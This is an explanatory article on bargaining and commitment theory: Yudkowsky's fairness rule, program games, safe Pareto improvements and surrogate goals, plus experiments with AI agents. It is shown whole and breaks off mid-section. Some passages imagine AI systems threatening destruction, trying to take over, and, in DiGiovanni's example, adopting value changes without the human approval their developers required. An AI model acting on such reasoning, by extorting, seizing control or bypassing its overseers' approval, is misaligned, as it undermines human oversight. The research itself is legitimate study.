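A bargainer who always adapts to the other side's demand can end up with almost nothing, but refusing ever to adapt gets nothing from anyone already committed to a high demand. Yudkowsky proposes a rule between these two for the ultimatum game. The responder accepts any offer she considers fair and refuses lower offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

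### Why greed doesn't pay

Suppose the responder thinks an even split of the $10 is fair. If the proposer tries to keep k dollars, where k is more than 5, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/k. His average payoff is then slightly below k × 5/k = $5. An even split would get him $5 for certain, so asking for any larger share slightly lowers his average payoff.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference article, gives a formula for "slightly below":

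chance of accepting = (5 / k)^1.01

His average is then 5 × (5/k)^0.01 dollars, which falls very slowly as k rises:

| He offers | He keeps | She accepts | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Low offers still cost her much more than they cost him. The rule only removes his reason for making them. Refusing everything below $5 would also remove it, but then two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts an offer of $4.99 about 998 times in 1,000.

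A simpler rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share on offer, so 40% for $4 and 10% for $1. The proposer also does best by offering half under this rule, but the responder then refuses a $5 offer half the time, and each player averages only $2.50. Doubling the probabilities fixes this, because she then accepts $5 every time, while her chance of accepting is 80% for $4 and 20% for $1. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts low offers more often than this, and about as often as she can without making them more profitable for the proposer than an even split.

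Once she has seen an offer of $4, both CDT and EDT recommend accepting it, so she can follow the rule only if she has made a credible commitment or is updateless. Arbital concedes that nobody has derived the rule from the principles of any such theory.

### Proposers who can't change their offer

Suppose the proposer is a machine that demands $9 whatever the responder does, like the rock with a 9 painted on it. The responder would earn the most by accepting $1 every time. Under the rule she accepts about 55% of the time, so she averages 55 cents and the machine averages $4.97. She gives up an average of 45 cents so that nobody can profit by building such a machine.

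A proposer can use the same rule against a responder who demands too much. If she insists on $9.99, as in Yudkowsky's argument against CDT, he offers it just under half the time. Otherwise he offers less, and she refuses. On average she gets slightly less than the $5 she could have had by asking for an even split.

Mikhail Samin, who has defended the rule, extends it to Chicken. With the payoffs from the first section, a driver who dares gets 4 if the other yields. If she yields to him with a probability just below three quarters, he averages just under 3, which is less than he would get if both yielded. If each driver loses 8 points in a crash, she can yield just under 11 times in 12 and still keep his average below 3. The worse the conflict, the less often she has to risk it, but she must still risk it sometimes, and with a severe enough threat even a small chance of refusing may be hard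 to accept.

### A second offer

These calculations assume that a refusal ends the game. If the proposer can try again, he can first propose to keep $9 and, if the responder refuses, offer an even split. He gets $9 about 55% of the time and $5 otherwise, an average of $7.21, and she averages $2.79. If she judges every offer separately, he can average $8.33 by raising his offer a dollar at a time, from $1 to $5.

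She could refuse to consider a second offer that was worse than fair, but this wouldn't stop him from falling back to an even split. To remove his profit, she has to accept his first offer less often. If r is the chance that he can come back with $5 after a refusal, he gains nothing by first offering $1 as long as

chance of accepting $1 ≤ (5 − 5r) / (9 − 5r)

This is 5/9 when r is 0, as before. It drops to 38% when r is one half and to zero when he can always come back.

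Samin answers that she should refuse all his early offers, explain her rule, and apply it only to his last and best offer. This works if she can tell which offer is the last. A critic pointed out that people also return with better offers for honest reasons. A buyer may have tried another seller and found the price higher than he expected, or either side may have learned something about what the goods are worth. If she turns all such people away, she loses many good trades, but if she deals with them, someone who planned two offers from the start can pretend to be one of them.

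### Disagreeing about what is fair

If the responder thinks her fair share of $10 is $6, she thinks the proposer's is $4. An even split would give him $5, so she accepts it just under four fifths of the time, which keeps his average just under $4. Her average is the same, even though he may have sincerely tried to be fair. If he thinks he deserves $6 and offers her $4, she accepts just under two thirds of the time and averages less than $2.67.

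She hasn't gained by setting a higher standard, since she would have averaged $5 from the even split if she had thought it fair. Arbital presents this as an advantage of the rule. If both sides follow it, neither does better by claiming more than the other thinks is fair. But the rule doesn't define fairness, and people who honestly disagree about it lose money on average each time they meet.

In the $10 game, an even split is the obvious standard. Another of Samin's critics argued that real negotiations involve many things to divide and leave far more room to disagree about what is fair, so refusals might waste almost as much as never giving in. The responder could lower her standard after refusing many offers, but then others could make low offers to get her to lower it. Samin thinks children learning to play with each other should adjust in this way, but he doesn't think mature agents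 dealing with strangers should, especially if the new standard favours one side.

### Meeting at an outcome that is worse for both

A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or refuse, so she has to refuse unfair offers with some probability to bring the proposer's average payoff below $5. When more outcomes are available, the two sides don't need to randomize. Yudkowsky proposed this nonrandom approach in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

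Yudkowsky imagines two agents, A and B, that can read each other's code and will play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 points if they always cooperate and 8 if they always defect. B might insist on defecting once while A cooperates throughout, which would give A 9 points and B 14. Yudkowsky thinks A should refuse, even though 9 points is more than the 8 from mutual defection, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would propose only this deal.

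Now suppose A thinks 12 each is fair, while B sincerely thinks A should get 11 and B 13. A can still accept 10 for itself and 11 for B, because B gets less than the 12 that A thinks is fair and so hasn't profited from having a different idea of fairness. B can accept for the same reason, since A gets less than the 11 that B thinks is fair. Both are better off than if they each got 8.

To find such outcomes, each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists others that are worse for both, with its own payoff falling faster than the other's. Yudkowsky's example of such a list begins with 100 points each, then 98 for the agent itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Suppose A uses this list, while B starts from 90 for A and 110 for B and gives up two points for every point that A loses. In each entry below, A's payoff comes first:

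| Steps down | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100 | 90, 110 |
| 1 | 98, 99 | 89, 108 |
| 5 | 90, 95 | 85, 100 |
| 10 | 80, 90 | 80, 90 |

They settle on 80 points for A and 90 for B. Together they lose 30 of the 200 points, which is still much better than an impasse if that would leave them with little.

Stuart Armstrong replied with a scheme that wastes less. Each side gets whatever the other considers its fair share, so A gets 90 and B gets 100. As in Yudkowsky's scheme, B can't gain by exaggerating, but here it can't lose either. If B claimed 150 and left A only 50, B would still get 100 and A would get 50. A commenter objected that a small error or a little spite could be enough to make B exaggerate. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, exaggerating would also lower B's own payoff, so B has a reason to be honest.

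Yudkowsky adds that the other side's alternatives matter. A seller might respond to a greedy buyer by offering half as many paperclips at a lower price per clip. This won't deter the buyer if a second seller will make the same offer, because the buyer then gets the full number of paperclips for less money. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 essay, generalises the idea to any number of players by giving each one a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

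### Why one side might opt out

The lists help only if both sides agree to use them. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni describes a case where one side would rather not use them. "Friendly" is an AI system with good values, and "Clippy" is one whose values clash with ours. Clippy doesn't mind conflict much and is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a damaging fight.

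Suppose they are dividing $10, and that without the lists Friendly would ask for only $2 to be safe, leaving Clippy with $8. With the lists, Friendly would lose much less from a disagreement, so it might ask for $5, and Clippy would end up with $5 or less. Clippy therefore opts out and keeps the threat of a fight.

Friendly could promise to ask for no more than $2 if Clippy took part. But Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have asked for if Clippy had opted out, which Clippy can't observe. DiGiovanni thinks such a promise may be harder to verify than most. He also suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident that Friendly will back down, but says this would need a separate argument.

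### Threats and facts of nature

Samin says that an agent should apply the rule even to a player whose behaviour looks fixed, and should never give in to a threat if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. Dai objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should obviously swerve, even though she knows nothing about its payoffs. She should also swerve for an animal that is too simple to predict her. But if she gives way to anything that can't reason about her, other agents have an incentive to become such things or to look like them.

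Samin replied that it depends on why the boulder is there. If her willingness to swerve had nothing to do with it, she should swerve. If someone became a boulder because he expected some drivers to swerve, she should treat him as a threat, even if he never thought about her in particular. Arbital makes the same distinction. A farmer shouldn't refuse a field's grain just because the yield is "unfair", but he should often refuse unfair offers from a robot that someone designed to make them.

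The same test covers people who negotiate through others. If a company sends an employee who has no power to offer a refund, arguing with him is useless. But the company chose to send him, so the customer should respond to the company's strategy. By contrast, a borrower should take it seriously when a bank warns her to pay her mortgage or lose her house, because repossessing the house is in the bank's interest whether or not the warning works.

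A responder often can't tell whether a low offer depends on her policy. Suppose a fraction s of proposers keep $9 for reasons unrelated to her, and the rest know her policy and choose whatever pays them best. If she always accepts $1, they all keep $9 and she gets $1. If she follows Yudkowsky's rule without trying to tell the two groups apart, the second group offers her $5, so she averages 5(1 − s) + 0.55s dollars. She does better with the rule unless s is above about 90%. This may explain why it seems sensible to refuse some low offers from strangers but never to stand in front of a boulder, since nearly all boulders are natural and the driver has much more than a dollar to lose.

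### Rivals who expected a different policy

In 2026 Samin and DiGiovanni debated the rule in a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda. Samin expected intelligent agents that follow LDT to solve the problem of incompatible demands straightforwardly. If everyone knows that an agent follows the rule, nobody gains by threatening it, and if someone threatens it by mistake, the agent still gives in much of the time.

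DiGiovanni accepted that it makes no sense to threaten an agent once you know it follows the rule. But a rival may have committed to its threat earlier, when it expected the agent to have a different policy. He had argued before that the rule prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or if the rest adapt to those that do, and threateners may refuse to adapt.

The figures in the first table show how easily this could happen. A proposer who keeps $9 loses only three cents on average if the responder follows the rule, and gains $4 if she accepts any offer. If he has to commit before he knows which kind of responder she is, keeping $9 looks better to him as long as he thinks the chance that she accepts any offer is above about one in 137.

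Arbital recognises this problem and suggests that a harsher rule may make sense when some responders give in too easily. If she accepts $1 only 20% of the time, he averages $1.80 against her, and he should try to keep $9 only if he thinks there is more than a 44% chance that he is facing a pushover. But if he has already committed by mistake, the harsher rule destroys the whole $10 in 80% of cases instead of 45%. The harsher rule therefore deters more rivals, but she loses more when it fails to deter one.

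The rival could avoid the mistake by finding out her policy first, but looking can be as risky for him as it is for a driver in Chicken. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni describes Bob, who can read Alice's bargaining program before choosing his own but fears that it will demand more from anyone who has read it. If Alice's program followed Yudkowsky's rule and responded the same way whether or not Bob had read it, he would lose nothing by reading it, but he can't be sure of that beforehand.

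Bob could instead try to predict Alice's policy, but DiGiovanni doubts that rational agents will always do this well. Bob may have seen how Alice bargained in the past, but probably over smaller stakes, and her beliefs about other agents may have changed since then. He could also ask what he would do in her place. But DiGiovanni expects capable agents to fall into several groups that reason differently, and this method would be accurate only within a group. DiGiovanni claims only that intelligence and the ability to make commitments don't rule out incompatible demands, not that such demands are inevitable.

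The rule also works only if one side is still free to respond. If Bob has committed to keeping $9 and Alice hasn't committed to anything, she can accept his offer 55% of the time. If both have committed to keeping $9, neither can apply the rule, and they get nothing.

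## Conditional commitments and making conflict cheaper

Bargainers like Alice and Bob might avoid incompatible demands by making conditional commitments, which depend on what the other side has committed to. A country could pass a climate law that takes effect only if its neighbours pass similar ones. AI systems might be able to make such commitments much more precisely, because one program can read another's source code before acting.

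### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs its owner's action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name "program equilibrium" to a pair of programs that are best responses to each other. In the simplest example, both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

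With the payoffs from the first section, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If Bob submits the matching program, Alice gets $1,000,000 by submitting it too. If she submits anything else, his program defects and she gets at most $1,000. So the matching program is a best response to itself.

Even a CDT agent will submit the matching program if she expects Bob to submit it too. Bob's program reads hers before it acts, so her choice of program causes his to cooperate or defect, whereas in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma she defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's. She also risks little if she is wrong about Bob, because against a program that always defects, or one that always cooperates, the matching program earns exactly as much as constant defection would. But she has to give up the ability to change programs after Bob's has read hers. If she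 could still change, she would defect, and Bob would have no reason to submit a program that relied on what it read.

The matching program is also fragile. It defects against a program that behaves identically but contains one extra space, so it only helps players who have agreed on the exact text beforehand.

More robust programs respond to what the other program does, however its code is written. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) describes one called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.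 If a proof of P existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The FairBots can prove this from each other's code, so by the theorem they can also prove P, and both cooperate. Against a program that defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a version in 2019 that simulates the other program instead of searching for a proof. Two programs that only simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, the simulations go about 100 levels deep on average before one cooperates immediately, and every level above then copies it. If a program always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it only 1% of the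 time, so it averages $11,000 instead of the $1,000,000 it would have earned by cooperating.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose millions of parameters mean little to another agent, and no general method can prove what an arbitrary program will do. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to read each other's. A language model can recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing, but it could presumably misread a program written to mislead it.

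### Revealing secrets to those who won't misuse them

An agent can read the other side's program and still not know facts that matter in a bargain, such as how strong the other side's army is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program games to cover such private information, using an example about war.

Suppose country A offers country B part of a territory worth $100 million, and they fight if B refuses. War costs each side $10 million. B would win 30% of the time if its army is weak and 70% of the time if it is strong, so a weak B will accept $20 million and a strong B will accept $60 million. Only B knows whether its army is strong, and A thinks there is a 25% chance that it is. If A offers $20 million, it keeps $80 million when B is weak and averages $20 million from a war when B is strong, for an overall average of $65 million.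 If A offers $60 million, it always keeps $40 million. A therefore offers $20 million, and they fight whenever B is strong.

A strong B could try to prevent the war by letting A's inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences that A could attack, so B keeps them out.

With conditional disclosure, B's program can reveal everything to A's program if A's program has committed to offering a strong B $70 million and not exploiting the weak point, and nothing otherwise. When B is strong, A then keeps $30 million instead of an average of $20 million, and B gets $70 million instead of $60 million.

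DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players can reach any feasible outcome in this way, as long as each player gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their secrets to it. The proof requires that players can verify what others disclose, so they can withhold information but can't lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build on Oesterheld's simulation method to keep the programs from waiting endlessly for each other to disclose first.

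### Why the split remains open

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to aim for. The demand game has no such outcome, except perhaps an even split, and nearly any division can be a program equilibrium. For example, Bob's program could ask for $9 if Alice's asks for $1, and for the whole $10 otherwise. Alice's best response is a program that asks for $1. But if she submits a similar program with the roles reversed, their demands are again incompatible.

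DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. These are the payoffs, Alice's first:

| | Payoffs if they agree on it |
|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3, 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1, 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| No agreement | 0, 0 |

Alice and Bob might each expect the other to submit a flexible program, which insists on its owner's favourite slot except against a program that always insists. A flexible program seems sensible because it wins against programs that give way and avoids a clash with those that won't. But the best response to it is a program that always insists. If they both reason this way, Alice's program insists on slot 1, Bob's insists on slot 2, and the two of them don't meet. This happens even though the programs can read each other perfectly,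 because Alice and Bob each chose a program based on a wrong guess about the other's.

### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol is an attempt to let agents discover such clashes before it is too late. It relies on a shared registry, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, that records when each commitment arrives. The registry enforces three main rules:

- Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, such as one minute.
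- Before the period ends, the agent sends a sealed decision to confirm or revert the commitment. The registry opens it afterwards, and anyone who learns of the decision early can cancel the commitment.
- A decision can depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding earlier.

The name refers to a driver in Chicken who throws out her steering wheel and gets one chance to catch it when it comes back. Suppose each driver loses 100 points in a crash, loses 20 by swerving, and gains 10 by daring while the other swerves. Alice registers a commitment to dare, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen hers. Ordinarily they would crash, but the protocol gives Bob most of a minute to notice the clash. He seals a decision to revert if Alice confirms, and Alice seals a decision to confirm. Bob therefore swerves and loses 20, while Alice gains 10.

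The delay also gives them time to find something better. For example, both could stop, with Bob publicly admitting that Alice is tougher and giving her a point. She would get 11 and he would lose only 1. But Alice would have to revert her commitment before Bob's new promise became binding. Another rule therefore lets Bob allow her decision to depend on his later one. Alice can refuse this if she would rather keep the pressure on him.

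Under the protocol, agents still race, but now to register first. This race does less damage than the original one because a hasty commitment isn't final and conflicting commitments don't have to end in a crash. But the first agent to register still gets the better deal, so agents have a reason to make large demands before they have thought much about them.

Bob could also confirm his commitment even though he was second, hoping that Alice would be too scared to confirm hers, or wanting a reputation for ruthlessness. Alice could evade the sealing rule by announcing her decision and paying a trusted third party to seal it in her name. The hardest problem is probably getting agents to use the registry. An AI system that can bind itself by altering its own code doesn't need to wait a minute, and a fast one would lose its advantage if it agreed to wait.

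### Safe Pareto improvements

The proposals so far try to prevent incompatible demands. Another approach accepts that agents may make them and tries to reduce the damage. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which he wrote in 2026 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. ("Better off" here includes cases where some are no worse off.) If p stands for the original strategies and f(p) for the changed ones, then for every agent and every possible p:

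payoff under f(p) ≥ payoff under p

Suppose two countries claim the same territory, worth $100 million, and each would have an even chance of winning a war that cost each side $10 million. They could agree to bargain as before, but to hold a lottery with the same odds instead of going to war if they fail to agree. Each would then average $50 million when bargaining fails, instead of the $40 million it would average from war. DiGiovanni notes that single combat between champions is a historical precedent, though he thinks the differences matter too.

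The countries don't have to agree on how to divide the territory or what would be fair. An SPI could therefore help even AI systems with clashing fairness rules. In examples like this one, both sides keep making the same demands, so neither loses bargaining power.

### A surrogate goal

The earliest example of an SPI is a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new goal that means nothing to the agent itself, in the hope that others will threaten the new goal instead of the things the agent values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

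For example, suppose that a rival demands $40 million from an AI agent and threatens to destroy its data centre, which is worth $100 million to the agent. Carrying out the threat would cost the rival $11 million. The agent therefore builds a successor that hates the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size as much as it would hate losing the data centre. Making the sphere would cost the rival $10 million. These are the payoffs in millions, judged by the agent's original values, with the agent's first:

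| | The successor pays | The successor refuses and the rival carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the data centre | −40, 40 | −100, −11 |
| Threat to make the sphere | −40, 40 | 0, −10 |

The successor sees a loss of $100 million in both rows, so it responds to both threats the same way. If it pays 80% of the time, the rival averages $29.8 million by threatening the data centre and $30 million by threatening to make the sphere, so he chooses the sphere. The agent's average loss falls from $52 million to $32 million.

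The agent avoids the damage from failed threats, but it resists extortion no better than before, since its successor still gives in four times out of five. The rival also gains a little, so he has no reason to object. He might raise his demand slightly because a failed threat now hurts him less, but DiGiovanni expects this effect to be very small when the two threats would hurt him almost equally.

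The successor has to treat the two threats almost exactly alike. The rival would go back to threatening the data centre if the successor paid less than about 79.6% of the time when he threatened to make the sphere, or if he merely suspected that it would. The agent can allow for such doubts by choosing a surrogate that is cheaper to threaten. If the sphere cost $5 million, the rival would still prefer to threaten to make it as long as he expected the successor to pay at least 77.3% of the time.

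An agent could do this without changing its values, by committing to concede to threats against the sphere exactly as often as it would concede to threats against the data centre. But others may find it easier to verify a change to the successor's goal.

Surrogate goals leave everyone better off than some default way of bargaining, but, as Oesterheld has pointed out, they may not be the best change the agent could make. The agent above might do better by building a successor that never pays, if rivals would then leave it alone. But the rival may ignore such a policy, as the discussion of updateless agents showed, and a surrogate goal would help in that kind of case.

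### Renegotiating when demands clash

A renegotiation program leaves an agent's goals unchanged. It works out what both sides' original programs would do against each other. If they would end in conflict and the other side also has a renegotiation program, it proposes an outcome that is better for both, and both sides carry it out if their proposals match. Otherwise it does what the original program would have done.

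In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor they will build together. One demands a 50% share of those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Since the demands are incompatible, the second system sets off the device. If both use renegotiation programs, they can keep their original demands but agree that, if the demands are incompatible, each will try to take over without the device. They still fight, but both prefer this to the device being set off.

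However, agents may disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the meeting example, Alice could propose slot 1 as the improvement on not meeting, while Bob could propose slot 2. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it could reproduce the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program names a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the conflict. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, the conflict goes ahead. The players need to use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under either rule.

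They then prove, under certain assumptions, that each player does at least as well by being willing to fall back on a particular minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get in any efficient agreement, meaning one that can't be made better for one player without making it worse for the other. In the meeting example, the efficient agreements are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them. The lowest payoff in any of these is 1 for Alice and 1 for Bob, so the minimum is 1 each, which they can get by meeting in slot 3.

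Alice can safely offer slot 3 as a last resort because it gives Bob only 1, the same as he would get by accepting her favourite, slot 1, so the offer gives him no reason to hold out. If she had instead offered to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, the average payoff of 2 would have given him a reason to reject slot 1 even if he would otherwise have accepted it. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that a compromise shouldn't reward the other side for having a different idea of fairness.

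She must also be able to make the offer conditional. Suppose without the offer she and Bob would have settled on an outcome that gave her 2 and him a little less than 1. If slot 3 were always in her set, the rule might pick it and leave her with only 1. So her program adds slot 3 only when she would otherwise get less than 1.

The floor protects agents from the worst conflicts but may not achieve much else. When two players divide $10, one efficient agreement gives the first player nothing and another gives the second player nothing, so the floor is zero for both, which is no better than an ordinary impasse. But if an impasse would lead to a fight that cost each of them $20, the floor would spare them the fight. In general, no player does worse than if it had given in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their method can't guarantee more, because players may remain too confident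 of getting their favourite outcome to accept a compromise.

The proof also requires Alice to be certain that Bob won't respond to her offer of a fallback by accepting fewer of the outcomes she wants. Lukas Finnveden found a problem with the reasoning behind this assumption. In the published version, Alice's program offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates in the same general way, so Bob risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks Alice could fix this by withdrawing the offer if Bob did so, but he hasn't yet formally confirmed that this works.

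### Why a party might refuse

An SPI guarantees an improvement only if the original strategies stay the same. If agents expect conflict to do little harm, they may choose more aggressive strategies, just as people with insurance may take more risks.

The Chicken game from the first section shows how much this can matter. When a crash costs each driver 8 points, each dares one time in ten in equilibrium. Suppose an SPI replaces the crash with an outcome worth 0 to each driver:

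| | Each dares | Both dare | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SPI | 10% | 1% | 2.80 |
| SPI, with the same strategies | 10% | 1% | 2.88 |
| SPI, with strategies that adjust to it | 50% | 25% | 2.00 |

The SPI gains each driver 0.08 points if both drive as before. But if both know that the crash is harmless, they dare much more often, and each ends up 0.8 points worse off than without the SPI. A driver who foresaw this would want to keep the crash dangerous.

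The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* overview lists higher demands as one of three obstacles to using SPIs, along with the selection problem and the possibility that agents opt out to signal aggression. An agent like Clippy in the previous section might opt out because it expects to get more when the other side fears a real fight.

DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which an agent can take part without inviting higher demands. He gives two candidates, and calls both working definitions:

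- Participation independence: the agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before choosing them, that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone, whether or not they take part, because it expects most of them to. If it had known that a particular opponent wouldn't take part, it would have demanded only 50% from that opponent.

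Under participation independence, the other side's demands don't depend on whether you take part, so taking part can't weaken your position. Renegotiation programs satisfy this condition automatically when agents choose their programs independently. But the condition doesn't prevent the loss in the last row of the table. Each driver there dares half the time against everyone, so neither gains by opting out, even though both would be better off if nobody had expected the SPI.

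Foreknowledge independence would prevent that loss, because each driver would choose as if the crash were still dangerous. It would also keep an agent from raising its demands because it expects an SPI, which backfires if the agent then meets someone who refuses to use one. DiGiovanni is less sure that other agents would insist on foreknowledge independence. It also seems harder to satisfy. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who, in 20 years, will hand his resources to an AI system with a surrogate goal. Knowing this, he might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how he trains his AI systems.

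Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which others may be unable to check. In program games, they can check by reading the agent's code. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might make checking easier if an agent delegated all its bargaining to a successor with such a goal, since others would only need to verify the change of goal.

Even perfectly readable code might not protect an agent that uses SPIs. An opponent that fears exploitation may avoid studying other agents closely and look only at whether they use SPIs. If it refuses to use SPIs itself and bargains harder against anyone who does, using them hurts even an agent that has kept its demands the same.

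### Promises that others can check only afterwards

Some SPIs don't require agents to read each other's programs. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study three kinds of promises that others can check by watching what happens.

The simplest commitment is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If two countries promise not to use a particular weapon, anyone who sees one of them use it knows that country has broken the promise.

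In a token game, the players first promise to base their actions in the real game on what they each announce, and then make their announcements. The announcements have no effect in themselves. For example, two countries could promise to hold a lottery if both announce "fight", and then each announce "fight" or "yield".

The third kind applies when players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default. They can then promise to take a better action that depends on those defaults, as renegotiation programs do.

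To show that such promises make everyone better off, researchers have to assume something about how people or programs will play the changed game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume, for example, that players never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The surrogate goal also relies on the second assumption, since the successor faces the same payoffs as before by its own values. The lottery changes how bad it is for both countries to choose "fight", so the assumption doesn't cover it, and they might announce "fight" more often than they would have fought.

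Finding a suitable promise can also be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for deciding whether an SPI exists in some cases, but they show that the problem is NP-hard in others, so no known method can solve every large instance in a reasonable time.

A promise of this kind still needs a penalty for breaking it, such as a fine or a loss of reputation. It may therefore be least reliable in the most destructive conflicts, where the side that breaks its promise might leave nobody able to punish it.

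### Committing before an improvement is possible

Better commitment devices don't necessarily end the race to commit. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both bind their successors during this delay, they discover too late that their demands add up to 120%.

Each system could have added a clause to withdraw its demand if the other's turned out to be incompatible. But a system that expected the other to see this clause might leave it out, since the other could then demand more and wait for the first to withdraw. The same fear drives agents to commit without looking. A mandatory delay would help here only if neither system could bind its successor without going through the delay.

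An SPI could make the resulting conflict less destructive, but only if the successors' instructions let them use one. Successors told to demand 60% and fight anyone who refuses have to fight even when both would prefer a lottery. If their instructions let them accept any substitute for fighting that leaves both sides better off, they can renegotiate without lowering their demands.

Oesterheld thinks agents should adopt surrogate goals before making other bargaining commitments. If an agent adopts the surrogate goal first, its successor will care about the threats it provokes when it decides how much to demand and how firmly to resist. If the agent settles these policies first, it has less reason to be cautious, because it knows the threats will target something it doesn't yet care about. Others may then refuse to go along with the surrogate goal.

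People could rule out an SPI by accident too. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval, a natural precaution against its acquiring bad ones. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by allowing the system to adopt surrogate goals without approval when it couldn't consult anyone.

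Waiting isn't always safe either. The existing proofs assume that agents commit simultaneously. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on this assumption, but he hasn't checked this carefully yet. Waiting could also rule out an SPI if the agent that moves second has less influence over whether the other side accepts it.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, though he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. His agenda includes testing whether current models make mistakes that would rule SPIs out. For now, he mainly asks AI developers to keep the option of using SPIs open where this is easy. He considers this less controversial than asking them to implement SPIs, but a conflict could break out before anyone has done so.

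## What experiments with people and AI agents show

Most of the arguments so far concern agents that calculate correctly and care only about their payoffs. People and current AI systems often behave differently, and experiments have begun to measure the differences.

### People refuse, imitate and split evenly

In laboratory ultimatum games, proposers usually offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders refuse offers below about 20% roughly half the time. If half of responders refuse $2 out of $10, a proposer who offers $2 earns $4 on average, while one who offers an even split almost always earns $5. These refusals therefore make a low offer less profitable than an even split, as Yudkowsky's rule would, although a responder following his rule would accept $2 somewhat more often.

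People refuse low offers even without a contract that binds them to do so, and they seem to care where an offer comes from. In 2003 Sanfey and colleagues had 19 people respond to proposed splits of $10, some from other people and some from a computer. They refused low offers more often when a person had made them. This fits the advice to resist threats but not facts of nature, though anger at unfair treatment would produce the same pattern.

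In 2015 Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer reported a laboratory test of Abreu and Gul's model, in which rational bargainers gain by imitating stubborn ones. Human participants bargained alongside computer players that never moved from a fixed demand. As the model predicts, people copied the stubborn players' demands. But they made aggressive demands too often, and their conflicts lasted longer than the model predicts. Other participants instead opened with demands low enough to be compatible with the stubborn players' demands. Because conflicts lasted longer than predicted, real contests of this kind may waste more than the model suggests.

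The equal splits in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment on commitments, described earlier, are consistent with self-interest. A responder who expected the proposer to commit to half could do no better than to commit to half too.

### Contracts that AI agents negotiate themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had language models play a board game in which they often need each other's help. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. A player must use a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue square. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the neutral corners. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. Each model was instructed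 to maximise its own score.

The 80 boards are of three types:

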